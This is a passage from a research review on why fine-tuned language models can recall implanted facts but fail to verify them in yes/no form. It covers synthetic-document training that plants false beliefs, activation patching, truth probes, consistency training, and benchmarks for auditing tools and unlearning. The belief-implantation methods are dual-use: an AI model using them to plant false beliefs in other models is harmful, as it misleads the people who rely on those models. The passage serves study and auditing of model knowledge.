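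The opening question tests verification and comes closer than anything else in these experiments to PersonaQA's yes/no questions. But the experimenters gave the model only claims they wanted it to accept, so the test doesn't show whether it would accept other claims too.

Training a model on documents about a false fact may raise the probability it assigns to made-up things being real. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including 24 they had made up, such as a mineral called orrenite. They compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. The original Qwen3-8B gave the made-up things an average probability of 0.8% of being real. For 25 models, each trained on documents about a single false fact, the average was 34.3%. The average for real things rose only from 94.6% to 96.3%.

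Document training seems to make models more willing to accept unfamiliar names in general. This might be partly why such a model says "yes" to an implanted claim, and it would show up as a higher false-alarm rate on a balanced test. The same check on the tagged version gave 11.6%, so the effect depends on how the training is done.

### Why these facts may hold up better than PersonaQA's

The success of document training shows that fine-tuning can produce knowledge that works in more than one format. The reason for the difference is less clear. Variety in the training text alone may not explain it, since PersonaQA's biographies and interviews were also varied.

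Slocum and colleagues also tested the effect of document variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing the number of different prompts used to generate them. At the lowest setting, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. More variety made little difference to scores on direct questions but greatly improved scores on tests of indirect consequences. Those tests are less like the yes/no questions that PersonaQA models failed than the direct questions are.

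The amount of text may have mattered more. Models usually began to adopt the false claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The PersonaQA models were trained on about 1,500 texts for each fact, counting repeats, and each text also covered five other attributes. But the PersonaQA facts didn't contradict established ones, and the models could already recall most of them. Repeating a smaller set of documents also worked well for the more plausible claims, so the number of different texts may matter less than the amount of training.

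What the documents say about a claim seems to matter too. Revising a set of poor documents improved the models substantially when the revisions made the text more consistent with the universe context or reinforced the claim more directly. Making the documents more realistic helped much less. A universe context gives the background, reasons and consequences of its claim. A biography can mention that Maria Silva likes hockey, but there is usually little reason to dwell on it.

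Even so, training on documents doesn't stop a model from learning claims that the text itself marks as false. In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and intended to make a language model believe something false. The notice made the egregious claims less likely to be learned, but the model learned the others about as well as before. Similarly, the edited models in Liu and colleagues' tests learned "English" from a sentence that denied it.

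The tests may account for some of the difference. Most document-trained models had just one implanted claim, and they had to choose between it and a truth from their original training. On a multiple-choice question about cakes, a model could pick 450°F simply because 40,000 recent training documents supported it. PersonaQA models, by contrast, had to distinguish between 100 people. Slocum and colleagues put 40 claims into a single model for the stricter probe, but those claims covered separate topics and so were much harder to confuse.

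## Measurements inside the model: why one question reaches a fact and another does not

We can't fully explain from a model's answers alone why it names Maria Silva's favourite sport but fails to confirm it, because several different faults would produce the same score. To tell the faults apart, researchers have to examine the model's activations as it processes a question, or change those activations and see how the answer changes. They have done this for several failures similar to the one on PersonaQA.

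### Four possible faults

| Explanation | What goes wrong | Finding that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Word association | Training makes "hockey" likely after Maria Silva's name, but gives the model nothing it can use to judge a claim about her | Activations for true and false questions about her look alike |
| Late recall | The model retrieves "hockey" only after the layers that could compare it with the sport in the question | The answer improves when researchers copy a late layer's vector into an earlier layer |
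| Misreading | The activations differ between true and false questions, but the answer doesn't follow the difference | A classifier can separate true from false questions, and the model's preference for "yes" can't |
| Answer bias | The model prefers "yes" more strongly on true questions, but a general lean towards one word outweighs this | AUC is well above 0.5 although accuracy is near 50% |

Late recall is possible because a model's layers run in a fixed order. If the model compares the two sports in layer 15 but retrieves "hockey" only in layer 25, the comparison can't use it. When a model writes the sport down first, the word becomes part of the text, and every layer can use it. That would explain why Allen-Zhu and Li's models couldn't classify people by their attributes until the models wrote those attributes out.

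The explanations can overlap. A model might have a weak association and also be heavily biased towards answering "no". The line between a word association and a usable fact isn't sharp either, since a strong enough link between a name and a sport could let a model recognise the pair as familiar.

Most of the evidence comes from two methods, probing and activation patching. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. If it works on new examples, the activations contain the information it predicts, though the model may not use that information. In activation patching, researchers replace an activation with one from another layer or another run, then let the model finish its answer. If the answer changes, the activation there affects the answer.

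### Moving a fact to another layer

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested something close to late recall, using questions that combine two facts. They fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. Before fine-tuning, the models knew at most about 6% of these facts. In one example, a model learned that the embryo expresses the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The researchers then asked it which drug targets the proteins expressed in the embryo.

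After training, the models recalled 97% or more of the single facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of these chained questions. They correctly answered 77% to 98% of questions that asked what two facts had in common, such as which protein carries both of two drugs. The right answer to those questions was usually the same word the model had learned to give for each fact separately. Combining facts was evidently not very difficult for the models when the trained word was still the answer. In a yes/no question about Maria Silva, the answer is "yes" or "no" instead of the trained word, "hockey."

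To find out where the chained questions went wrong, Dai and colleagues used what they call self-patching. They took the vectors at the name in the question ("embryo" in the example) from one layer and put them into another layer of the same model, working on the same question. They did this for every pair of layers. The vectors came from the model's own work on that question, so patching moved information around without adding any. These are the scores for chained biomedical questions:

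| Model | No change | Reasoning written out first | Vectors from an unrelated fact | Vectors from another layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

The last column is an upper limit, because it uses the layers that worked best. Even so, the models had clearly computed much of what they needed to answer and failed to use it. Writing out the reasoning helped less, and it lowered scores on the questions about what two facts had in common, where the 7B model fell from 77% to 40%.

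Copying vectors from late layers into the middle of the network often fixed the answer, which suggests late recall. But vectors from early layers also worked, and Dai and colleagues reject a simple timing explanation because information already present in an early layer can't be arriving too late. They propose that the model holds the fact in early and late layers, but that the middle layers, which combine facts, don't get it in a form they can use. Alternatively, the early vectors may carry little more than the name itself, and copying the name into the middle layers might let them look up the fact again.

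They also followed two facts through training. Patching rarely helped before the model had memorised a fact. Once it had, patching worked between some pairs of layers, and the number of these pairs grew with further training. For one fact it grew until the model no longer needed patching, but for the other it stopped growing before then, probably because a model that already answers its training questions correctly has almost no error left to learn from.

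The proposed remedy adds a term to the training objective, so that training continues to move the fact after the model has memorised it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T}\frac{\lVert h_i^{\text{mid}} - h_i^{\text{late}}\rVert^2}{\lVert h_i^{\text{late}}\rVert^2}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the answer. T is the set of tokens in the name, and h^mid and h^late are the vectors for a token halfway and three-quarters of the way through the network. The added term pulls the middle vector towards the late one, which it treats as fixed, and λ sets how strongly. With λ = 1, accuracy on chained questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about a fifth in two Llama models, though the training data contained no chained questions. Recall of single facts stayed the same. On Qwen2.5-3B, applying the term to the tokens before the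 name, or between two late layers, had little or no effect.

If the PersonaQA models answer "Is Maria Silva's favourite sport hockey?" by retrieving her sport and comparing it, they could have the same fault. The comparison would need "hockey" in a particular part of the network, and training to write biographies doesn't reward putting it there. But nobody has tried self-patching on yes/no questions about implanted facts, and a model may answer them without recalling anything.

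### Verification that doesn't pass through recall

The models that Davidson and colleagues trained could verify invented facts before they could recall them, so they can't have been verifying them by recalling the answer. During later training on unrelated facts, the models' loss on the original sentences rose as recall collapsed, while verification declined less. Loss measures how well a model predicts the next word, so we would expect it to follow recall. A developer who watches only the loss therefore won't notice a gap between recall and verification, whichever is stronger.

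*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports a similar separation for facts that 13 models had learned in their original training. Open-ended questions were much harder when reversed to ask for the other end of the fact. Reversal made far less difference to multiple-choice questions, which became easier for nine of the models. The comparison covers only facts that the models had encoded, according to the paper's tests, but the pattern was the same without that restriction.

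Both results fit a link between two names that a model can check from either end when the question includes both. This is an inference from scores, since neither study looked at activations. It makes PersonaQA harder to explain by word association. The models could name Maria Silva's sport, so they presumably had a link between "Maria Silva" and "hockey", and that link alone might be enough for a model to prefer hockey to cricket. Some other fault must then have kept the link from producing a "yes".

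### The vector just before the answer

Jang and colleagues used patching to find out why their statements-only model could complete "The capital of X is" but not the list form, "- Capital of X:". They replaced the vector at the last token before the answer. Putting the statement's vector into the list form raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. The opposite swap lowered accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. Neither a random vector of the same length nor a swap at the country's name restored the answer.

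The patched vector carried something like a signal to give the answer now, not the capital itself. It worked nearly as well when it came from a sentence about a different country (95.1%), and even from one about a currency (94.6%) or a population (92.8%). Much of the signal lay in a single direction, which Jang and colleagues calculated by subtracting the vector for "The value of X:" from the vector for "The value of X is". Adding that difference alone to the list form raised accuracy to 92.1%.

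These figures come from the fourth layer, where much of the effect is due to the word "is". A vector from a prompt that named no country still gave 73.4%. Two layers later, such a vector gave only 2%, while vectors from prompts that named a country gave 70% to 78%, so by then the model had combined the wording with the country's name.

Dai and colleagues found nearly the reverse pattern for their chained questions. Patching worked best at the name (64% in one comparison, against 14% at a random token) and less well at the last token (40%). The two experiments therefore seem to involve different faults. The middle layers lacked the first fact in usable form in the chained questions, while in the list form the model had the information it needed at the country's name but did not retrieve it at the end of the prompt.

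Jang and colleagues also changed the vector during training rather than during testing. While the model learned each capital from an ordinary statement, they shifted the vector before the answer towards the one that a different form of request produces. They then tested the model without changing the vector. Accuracy on "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to calculate the shift, rose from 2.4% to 94.3%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it rose from 48.2% to 99.3%, though a random shift also raised it to 72.2%.

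So the activations present while a model learns a fact partly determine which requests will later retrieve it. The PersonaQA models learned everything about Maria Silva while writing biographies and interviews, and their activations then may differ a lot from those just before a "yes" or "no". Of the four explanations, this comes closest to misreading, since the fact is in the weights but the model fails to retrieve it. However, every request in these experiments asked for the capital itself. Adding the same direction to a yes/no question about Maria Silva would presumably make the model answer "hockey" rather than "yes" or "no".

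### Answers that go against the activations

Laubrock tested misreading directly by comparing six base models, which have had only their original training, with the post-trained versions that developers had turned into assistants. The models had to say whether German texts came from a person or an AI. He used d′ to measure how well probes could separate the two kinds of text and how well the models' own preference for one answer separated them.

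The probes did well in every model, with a median d′ of 1.35 on short chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper passages and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The d′ of the models' own answers was mostly close to zero and often below it. On the newspaper passages, the post-trained Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.01, meaning it favored the answer "AI" more strongly for texts by people than for texts by AI. An overall preference for one answer can't produce a negative d′, so these models were using the information in their activations incorrectly.

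In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. On a balanced test, such a model would score about 50% whether its preferences ordered the texts well, randomly or in reverse, so we can't use the PersonaQA accuracy to tell misreading from answer bias.

Post-training made the authorship answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons with the same prompt, and lowered d′ by 0.34 on average. To see where the change was, Laubrock exchanged activations between a base model and a later version of it, halfway through the network. The later version of a model called Apertus had a d′ of −0.04 on the textbook summaries, against 0.43 for the base model. With the base model's vectors for the text, it still scored only −0.11. With the base model's vectors for the question that followed the text, it scored 0.41. By this depth, the harm lay mainly in how the question picked up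 information about the text. (In the lower layers of Apertus, the vectors for the text mattered too.)

A model can judge authorship from the text in its prompt, but it has to recall Maria Silva's sport from its weights. A second test in the same study is closer to PersonaQA because it also relies on stored facts. The models judged whether negated statements were true, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Several base models answered poorly, although probes could read the truth almost perfectly from their activations, and this time post-training fixed the answers. By the middle of the network, the fix was again present in the vectors after the statement. The models learned these facts in their original training, so the result shows that a model can answer wrongly about a fact it represents well, but not that this happens with implanted facts.

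How a model uses its own activations also seems easy to change. Laubrock fine-tuned one base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, both with and without about 2,000 added examples that correctly labelled who wrote a news text. The added examples improved the model's answers on newspaper passages and textbook summaries but reversed its answers on chat messages. Probes trained on newspaper passages made the same error on the chats, so the model had probably learned signs of AI writing that hold for news but not for casual messages. A little training on yes/no questions might connect the PersonaQA facts to the right answers, but it could also teach the model a rule that works only for the questions in the training set.

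### Truth probes on altered statements

Near-perfect probe scores can be too favourable if the activations separate true from false that clearly only for ordinary, well-formed statements. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, using ten models from four families, with 1 to 70 billion weights. They altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, reordering the words to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, or machine-translating them into French and Spanish.

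They trained new probes on each altered set, so a low score means that true and false statements had become harder to separate in the activations. The old probes could have scored low simply because they didn't transfer to the altered sets.

On simple statements in their original form, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUC of at least 0.96. Their scores fell as the alterations made the text less probable to the model. The model's own true/false answers, measured by their probabilities, declined more steeply, with a slope of −0.64 against −0.43 and −0.46 for the probes. The alterations apparently damaged both the model's representation of truth and its use of that representation. On questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, the probe scores fell about as fast for questions the model could answer correctly as for the whole set.

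Haller and colleagues conclude that models learn shallow knowledge tied to familiar wording. This lends some support to word association, and to Karvonen and colleagues' guess about the PersonaQA facts. But most of the alterations were noise, whereas "Is Maria Silva's favourite sport hockey?" is an ordinary sentence. The two alterations that kept the text fluent gave opposite results. Negation did not lower scores for the more flexible of the two kinds of probe, which agrees with what Laubrock found. Translation lowered scores considerably, even though the model gave the translated statements no lower probability. Mistakes by the translation program could explain part of that drop.

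### The opposite failure

If yes/no and multiple-choice questions were simply harder for fine-tuned models, open-ended answers should be the last to suffer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, found a case where they suffered first. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, with answers that gave the correct option and an explanation. Then they tested it on subjects outside the training data:

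| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (the training task), multiple choice | 58.1% | 59.4% |
| MMLU, non-medical subjects, multiple choice | 64.8% | 65.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), multiple choice | 44.2% | 42.7% |
| TriviaQA, open-ended, exact match | 65.0% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA, open-ended, word overlap | 71.0% | 56.6% |
| PopQA, open-ended, exact match | 19.3% | 11.6% |

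These benchmarks cover different facts, so the researchers also tested the same facts in both formats. On this matched set, open-ended accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. The first token of the right answer also remained near the top of the model's predictions.

Much of the drop came from the form of the answers. Chen and colleagues examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before the training and incorrectly after it. In 77.3% of them, the answer had the wrong format or length; for instance, the model began with the right name and then added an explanation. With four worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 90% of the 300 correctly again. Scoring by exact match therefore greatly overstated the loss, although some answers did name the wrong thing.

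A learned habit of explaining masked facts the model had learned, a problem similar to answer bias. The model had been trained to choose an option and justify it, and afterwards it could still choose but was less able to give a short answer. The PersonaQA models had been trained to produce facts about a person from a name, and they could produce those facts but not judge whether they were true. In both cases, performance held up best in the format closest to the training.

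One exception to the pattern is Qwen2.5-7B, whose TruthfulQA score fell from 64.8% to 49.0% after the same medical training, even though that test is also multiple choice. Training on one set of multiple-choice questions evidently doesn't prevent losses on every other set.

### What remains to be measured in the PersonaQA models

None of these studies examined the activations of the PersonaQA models while they answered yes/no questions. The indirect evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues' probes for the attributes of invented people were right only 25% of the time, but some Activation Oracles answered yes/no questions more accurately than the models whose activations they read.

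A truth probe would be easier to train on these models than the attribute probes that Karvonen and colleagues had to do without, because it needs only two classes. One true and one false question for each of the 600 facts would give 600 examples per class. Training the probe on 80 of the people and testing it on the other 20 would keep it from succeeding by memorising the answers, provided that each sport or food appeared equally often in true and false questions. The activations should come from the end of the question rather than from a bare name.

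## Experiments that change the training data to cover more formats

None of the 50,000 texts used to train the PersonaQA models showed a user asking a yes/no question about one of the invented people. If that is why the models failed on such questions, adding some to the training data should close the gap. The experiments below don't try this on PersonaQA, but they vary the training format in other ways and check which questions the models can answer.

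### Practice in four formats

Liu and colleagues, who devised the four-format test, also tested whether training on all four formats makes a model more consistent. They split their 11,842 items into 9,476 for training and 2,366 for testing before rewriting them, so no version of a test item appeared in the training data. They then fine-tuned all 9 billion weights of GLM4-9B on several training sets, making one pass through each.

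An item left as multiple choice gave three training examples, one for each paraphrase, and an item expanded into all four formats gave 12. One training set expanded every item. Two others expanded only 30%, chosen either at random or because the original model's accuracy on them varied most between formats. A fourth contained only multiple-choice questions, repeated until it was as large as the 30% sets. These are the shares of test items that each model answered correctly:

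| Training data | At least one format | All four formats | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill-in-the-blank | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 76.7% | 12.1% | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| All items expanded | 92.2% | 19.6% | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% |
| 30% expanded, random | 90.4% | 17.0% | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% |
| 30% expanded, targeted | 90.2% | 17.8% | 51.1% | 73.9% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
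| Multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% |

Expanding all the training items raised the share of test items solved in all four formats (pass^4) from 12.08% to 19.61%. Expanding a random 10% gave more than half of that gain, a random 30% gave about two-thirds, and the targeted 30% gave three-quarters, though the two 30% results differ by only about 19 test items. Multiple-choice training improved multiple-choice scores but left pass^4 at 12.09%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gains.

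Llama-3.1-8B started lower and improved more. Its pass^4 rose from 6.7% to 13.4% with full expansion, 13.0% with the random 30% and 11.9% with the targeted 30%. Multiple-choice training again barely changed the score (6.8%). Two larger models scored higher without any of this training, Llama-3.1-70B at 15.3% and GLM4-32B at 26.0%. Full expansion raised GLM4-32B to 31.1%.

The models still got most items wrong in at least one format. For GLM4-9B after full expansion, this was true of 80% of all test items and nearly 80% of those it could solve in some format. Guessing on true/false questions inflates the second group, so the items that the model got right in the open-ended format are more informative. Of these, it solved 45% in all three other formats before fine-tuning and 57% after full expansion.

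The true/false score rose the most, by 15 points. Corrected for guessing, the share of items known went from about 25% to about 55%, which is surprising because the fine-tuning data contained none of the facts in the test. The model may have become better at using what it knew, or stopped favouring one answer. It may also have picked up clues in the wording, because the same four language models wrote the true and false statements for both training and testing. Liu and colleagues also tried BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of difficult tasks, where full expansion raised true/false accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.3%, and multiple-choice training raised it to 62.6%. Those tasks mostly test reasoning, so they might not detect better access to facts, but the result is still a reason to be careful about the 15-point gain.

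The test items were held out, so anything the model knew about them came from its original training. The study therefore measures how well the model handles formats more than how well it can access newly implanted facts.

### Teaching new facts in different formats

Two studies from 2025 kept the new facts the same and changed the form in which models learned them. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) first took the usual approach of fine-tuning on documents, training Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024. When asked questions such as what heat index a town in the Philippines had recorded that April, the model got 11% right.

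To find out why, they fine-tuned nearly 700 Gemini 1.5 models on smaller sets of facts. A typical set had 20 facts about one real or invented subject, written up in about 200,000 characters, enough for 777 question-and-answer pairs or about 100 encyclopedia-style articles. Other versions used longer conversations, role-play in which the model answered as the subject, or problems whose worked solutions relied on a fact. The researchers kept only test questions that a model could answer when the facts were in its prompt, so a wrong answer was unlikely to mean the question was too hard.

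On direct questions, models trained on question-and-answer pairs had the highest scores in the experiment, and models trained on articles did badly. Question-and-answer training also gave the best results even when the test was to fill a gap in an article or finish one. Reasoning problems were the only exception. Models trained on worked problems did best on those, though still not well, and were weaker on direct questions. The pattern was the same for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash.

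Matching the training format to the test format therefore helps, but it doesn't fully explain the results, because training on articles didn't give the highest accuracy on article-style tests. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have trouble retrieving a fact embedded in a long text. The PersonaQA models were also trained on documents, yet they recalled most of the facts, perhaps because the biographies were short and repeated each fact many times. The number of facts matters too. In the Gemini experiments, accuracy fell as that number grew from 20 to 4,000, even though the training text grew in proportion.

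Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, used 126 facts about recent events such as the 2024 Olympics and the US presidential election. They turned each fact into a question with its answer, a sentence with a blank, a French sentence to translate into English, and a sentence to convert into JSON, a structured data format. They trained a separate copy of each model on each version. One test asked directly for the fact in new words. The other used broader questions that drew on it. In each cell below, the direct score comes first and the broader one second:

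| Model | Questions and answers | Blanks | Translation | Text to JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 54% / 24% | 21% / 12% | 14% / 12% | 7% / 7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% / 30% | 40% / 19% | 12% / 12% | 29% / 9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% / 23% | 36% / 24% | 22% / 9% | 17% / 20% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 56% / 24% | 35% / 8% | 20% / 19% | 25% / 23% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45% / 21% | 40% / 14% | 14% / 9% | 23% / 19% |

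Before training, the four open models answered between 2% and 16% of the direct questions. The paper gives 48% as the average direct score after question-and-answer training, but these five models average 53%. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models learned more from every format, and the formats ranked in the same order. The 72B model scored 72% after question-and-answer training and 34% after translation training.

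Jan and colleagues conclude that models retain more from tasks that require comprehension. A simpler explanation is based on the training objective. A translation prompt already contains the fact in French, so the model can produce the right English words without storing anything about the event. The model can learn to answer a question only by storing the answer in its weights, because the prompt doesn't include it. This assumes that the objective covered only the model's replies, as is usual in this kind of fine-tuning.

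The same reasoning applies to "Is Maria Silva's favourite sport hockey?", which contains the whole fact and leaves the model to predict only "yes". Training on yes/no questions alone might teach the model to verify facts but very little about recalling them, so it would make more sense to add these questions to the biographies than to replace the biographies.

Neither study included a yes/no test, so they show only that the training format affects recall. The drop on Jan and colleagues' broader questions is also hard to interpret. One asks for a list of all US presidents who have faced an assassination attempt, which requires knowing far more than the one implanted fact about Donald Trump.

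### Practice on some facts, access to others

The order of training can matter as much as the format. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models trained on one biography per person and then on questions about half of the people could answer few questions about the other half. Mixing the questions in with the biographies from the start raised accuracy on the other half to nearly 90%. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) examines the activations to find the cause. With mixed training, the activation vector for a person in a biography becomes similar to the vector for the same person in a question. The mixed-trained models store no more facts than the others, but apparently they retrieve them in a common way across the two formats.

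Jang and colleagues got a similar effect by training one copy of their model on other countries' capitals in five forms before it learned the new facts. These results make it plausible that training a model on yes/no questions about some people would help it answer them about others. But every question in these studies asked for the missing part of a fact. A model could learn to retrieve "hockey" in response to any such question and still be no better at using it to answer a yes/no question.

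### Training a model to agree with itself

Another line of research trains recall and verification together, using the model's own answers. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ChatGPT, which in September 2023 answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8 but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. The model acts as a generator when it produces an answer and as a validator when it judges one. Generator-validator consistency is how often the two agree.

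A model that approved of everything would agree with itself perfectly, so the test sometimes asks the generator for a wrong answer on purpose. Let r be 1 if the request was for a right answer and −1 if it was for a wrong one, and let v be 1 if the validator then says "true" and −1 if it says "false". A case counts as consistent if

$$v(x, g(x, r)) = r$$

where x is the question and g(x, r) is the generated answer. For factual questions, the researchers instead have the model write a right and a misleading answer, then ask it which is right, with the two in random order. In both versions guessing scores 50%. GPT-4 averaged 76% across five tasks and Alpaca-30B, an open model of the time, averaged 60% across six.

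The remedy, consistency fine-tuning, needs no answer key. The model answers many questions and judges its own answers. The researchers discard the pairs in which answer and judgment disagree, train the model on the rest, and repeat the process with the improved model. Three rounds raised Alpaca-30B's average consistency from 65% to 94%. The starting figure is higher here because the model wrote out its reasoning on two arithmetic tasks. Training on all the pairs gave no improvement.

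On factual questions, though, consistency rose much more than accuracy, which is possible because a model can agree with itself and be wrong both times. Consistency went from 79.9% to 96.4%, while the validator's accuracy rose from 65.4% to 69.6% and the generator's from 66.3% to 67.5%. Consistency also rose from 71% to 86% on a set of questions that the training hadn't used.

Li and colleagues suggest that when a model is much better at either recall or verification, this training mostly improves the weaker skill. The PersonaQA models recall facts well but verify them poorly, so their yes/no answers should improve. The method would in effect train them on yes/no questions using their own recalled answers as the correct ones, and over 80% of those would be right.

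Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, work in the opposite direction and use the validator to improve the generator. They start from a problem with comparing the two. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be right, and a good validator should accept both, but a generator will give the second a low probability because people say it less often. They correct for this by subtracting how readily the model gives the same answer y when asked for a wrong one:

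$$s(y) = \log P(y \mid \text{asked for a right answer}) - \log P(y \mid \text{asked for a wrong answer})$$

Their training method, FLORA, trains the model on pairs of candidate answers so that this score ranks them as the validator does. It can also use a variant of the score that takes less compute, which subtracts the log-probability the model gives the answer when it sees no question. On a test of following instructions, FLORA raised the correlation between the two sides in Gemma-2-9B from 0.36 to 0.63, while a version of the 2023 method lowered it to 0.01. On naming members of a category, the task closest to factual recall, FLORA raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.74, about the same as an earlier ranking method without the correction.

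FLORA suits tasks where the model validates answers better than it generates them. PersonaQA shows the opposite pattern, so pulling the model's good recall towards its near-random verification could damage the recall. Rodriguez and colleagues also score fixed sets of candidate answers, and they don't show that the answers the model would generate itself get better.

### Would yes/no training only teach the test?

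Suppose adding yes/no questions about all 100 PersonaQA people to the training data raised the yes/no score from 55% to 95%. That would help anyone who needed those particular answers, but the model could have learned each "yes" and "no" separately, without connecting it to what it recalls about the person. It might then still fail yes/no questions about facts implanted later.

Splitting the people would tell the two possibilities apart. The model would train on biographies of all 100, and on yes/no questions about only 50. The test would be a balanced set of yes/no questions about the other 50, scored by AUC as well as accuracy:

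| Result for the 50 people without yes/no training | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy stays near 55%, though it rises for the other 50 | The model memorised individual answers |
| Accuracy rises but AUC doesn't | Training removed a lean towards "yes" or "no" |
| Accuracy and AUC both rise | The model learned to use stored facts in yes/no answers |

In the last case, the yes/no questions would have added no information about the people in the test, so the facts must already have been in the weights, and the practice made them usable. The objection that such training doesn't deepen knowledge would be correct in a way, but the result would also show that the problem wasn't missing knowledge.

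Two comparison models would help explain a rise in yes/no accuracy. One would be trained on the same number of open-ended questions about the first 50 people, much as Liu and colleagues matched their sets for size. The other would be trained on yes/no questions about well-known facts. If the second did just as well, general practice with the format would be enough, even without questions about implanted facts. Multiple-choice questions about the held-out people would show whether the benefit extends beyond the practised format.

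A failure would be harder to interpret, because 50 people may be too few. Allen-Zhu and Li's small models needed practice on tens of thousands of people to reliably classify birth months as even or odd. The PersonaQA models had answered many yes/no questions before they learned about Maria Silva, so they should need far less practice, but nobody knows how much they would need. If the held-out score didn't change, the next step would be to repeat the experiment with more invented people.

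## What this means for benchmarks that use one question style

A benchmark that asks about each fact in only one format can't reveal a gap like the one on PersonaQA, where models scored over 80% on open-ended questions and about 55% on yes/no questions. As a result, a benchmark that tests learning overstates how much a model has learned if its format is easy, and one that tests forgetting overstates how much a model has forgotten if its format is hard.

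### Benchmarks for newly learned facts

Experiments on teaching models new facts often score only answers the model has to produce, as Jan and colleagues did with their 126 recent events. This can hide differences between training methods. Zhang and colleagues used both plain statements and indirect text for training. The two would have seemed equally good if judged only by the open-ended question about a city's famous animal, but the plain statements led to far lower multiple-choice scores.

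At the other extreme, the KR-Test never has the model generate text. Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, designed it for checking a model repeatedly during fine-tuning. Developers usually watch perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text on average, but it also improves when the model merely picks up the style of the text. For the KR-Test, a language model divides the training text into passages and writes items about each one. Each item has a short context, a true continuation and a false one of similar length and style. For a context about a fungus found in Turkey, the true continuation says that its North American range extends north to Alaska, and the false one says that it extends only to the southern United States. The test adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to each continuation's tokens after the context, stopping both sums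 at the length of the shorter continuation. The model gets the item right if the true continuation has the higher total.

GPT-4o mini chose correctly 99.56% of the time when given the source paragraph, while models that hadn't trained on the text scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A model can pass such an item without being able to state the fact. Suppose it gives "hockey" a probability of 3% as Maria Silva's favourite sport, "cricket" 1% and "football" 40%. It passes because it ranks hockey above cricket, but if asked for her favourite sport, it will answer football. Zibakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The test would probably also miss the PersonaQA gap, because continuing a sentence about Maria Silva is close to what those models were trained to do.

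Stopping the comparison at the end of the shorter continuation also adds some noise. If each word in the fungus example is one token, the comparison ends before "United States", so the result depends partly on whether "north" or "only" is more likely to follow "extends". These effects seem to average out over many items, since untrained models score near 50%, but they make any single item unreliable.

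Zibakhsh and colleagues used the KR-Test to compare places to put LoRA adapters in Llama-3.2-1B. Adapters on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, scored higher than adapters of the same size on the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The result might be useful to anyone implanting facts, but the researchers didn't check whether the same placement is best for open-ended or yes/no questions.

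### Benchmarks for auditing tools

When a benchmark tests an auditing tool on implanted facts, uneven knowledge in the target model leaves the best attainable score unknown. Activation Oracles for the openly available PersonaQA models scored about 14% on open-ended questions, or about 9% of the facts after correcting for guessing. That is roughly one available fact in nine if the activations contained the 80% that the target models could recall, but nearly all the available facts if the activations contained only the 10% that the yes/no score implies.

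Neither percentage measures what was in the activations, so we can't use the benchmark to determine which description is more accurate. We can still use it to rank two tools tested on the same activations, since the same limit applies to both, but not to measure how much the tools could still improve.

An experimenter could test the target model on each fact in several formats, then score the tool separately on facts the target gets right in every format and facts it gets right in only some. A much higher score on the first group would suggest that weak storage explains part of the tool's failure. The target's own score isn't a firm upper limit on the tool's score, though, because some of the oracles beat their target models on yes/no questions.

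### Facts that survive unlearning in another format

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private information about a person. Tests of unlearning often ask open-ended questions and check that the right answer no longer appears. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) added yes/no and multiple-choice questions to see whether the knowledge was gone or the model had only learned to say something else.

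The paper tests two methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using five pairs of people with Wikipedia articles. WHP+, an existing method, trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name swapped in. DF-MCQ, which the paper introduces, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the options of multiple-choice questions about the target. "Overlap" in the table is the share of the correct answer's wording that appears in the model's response.

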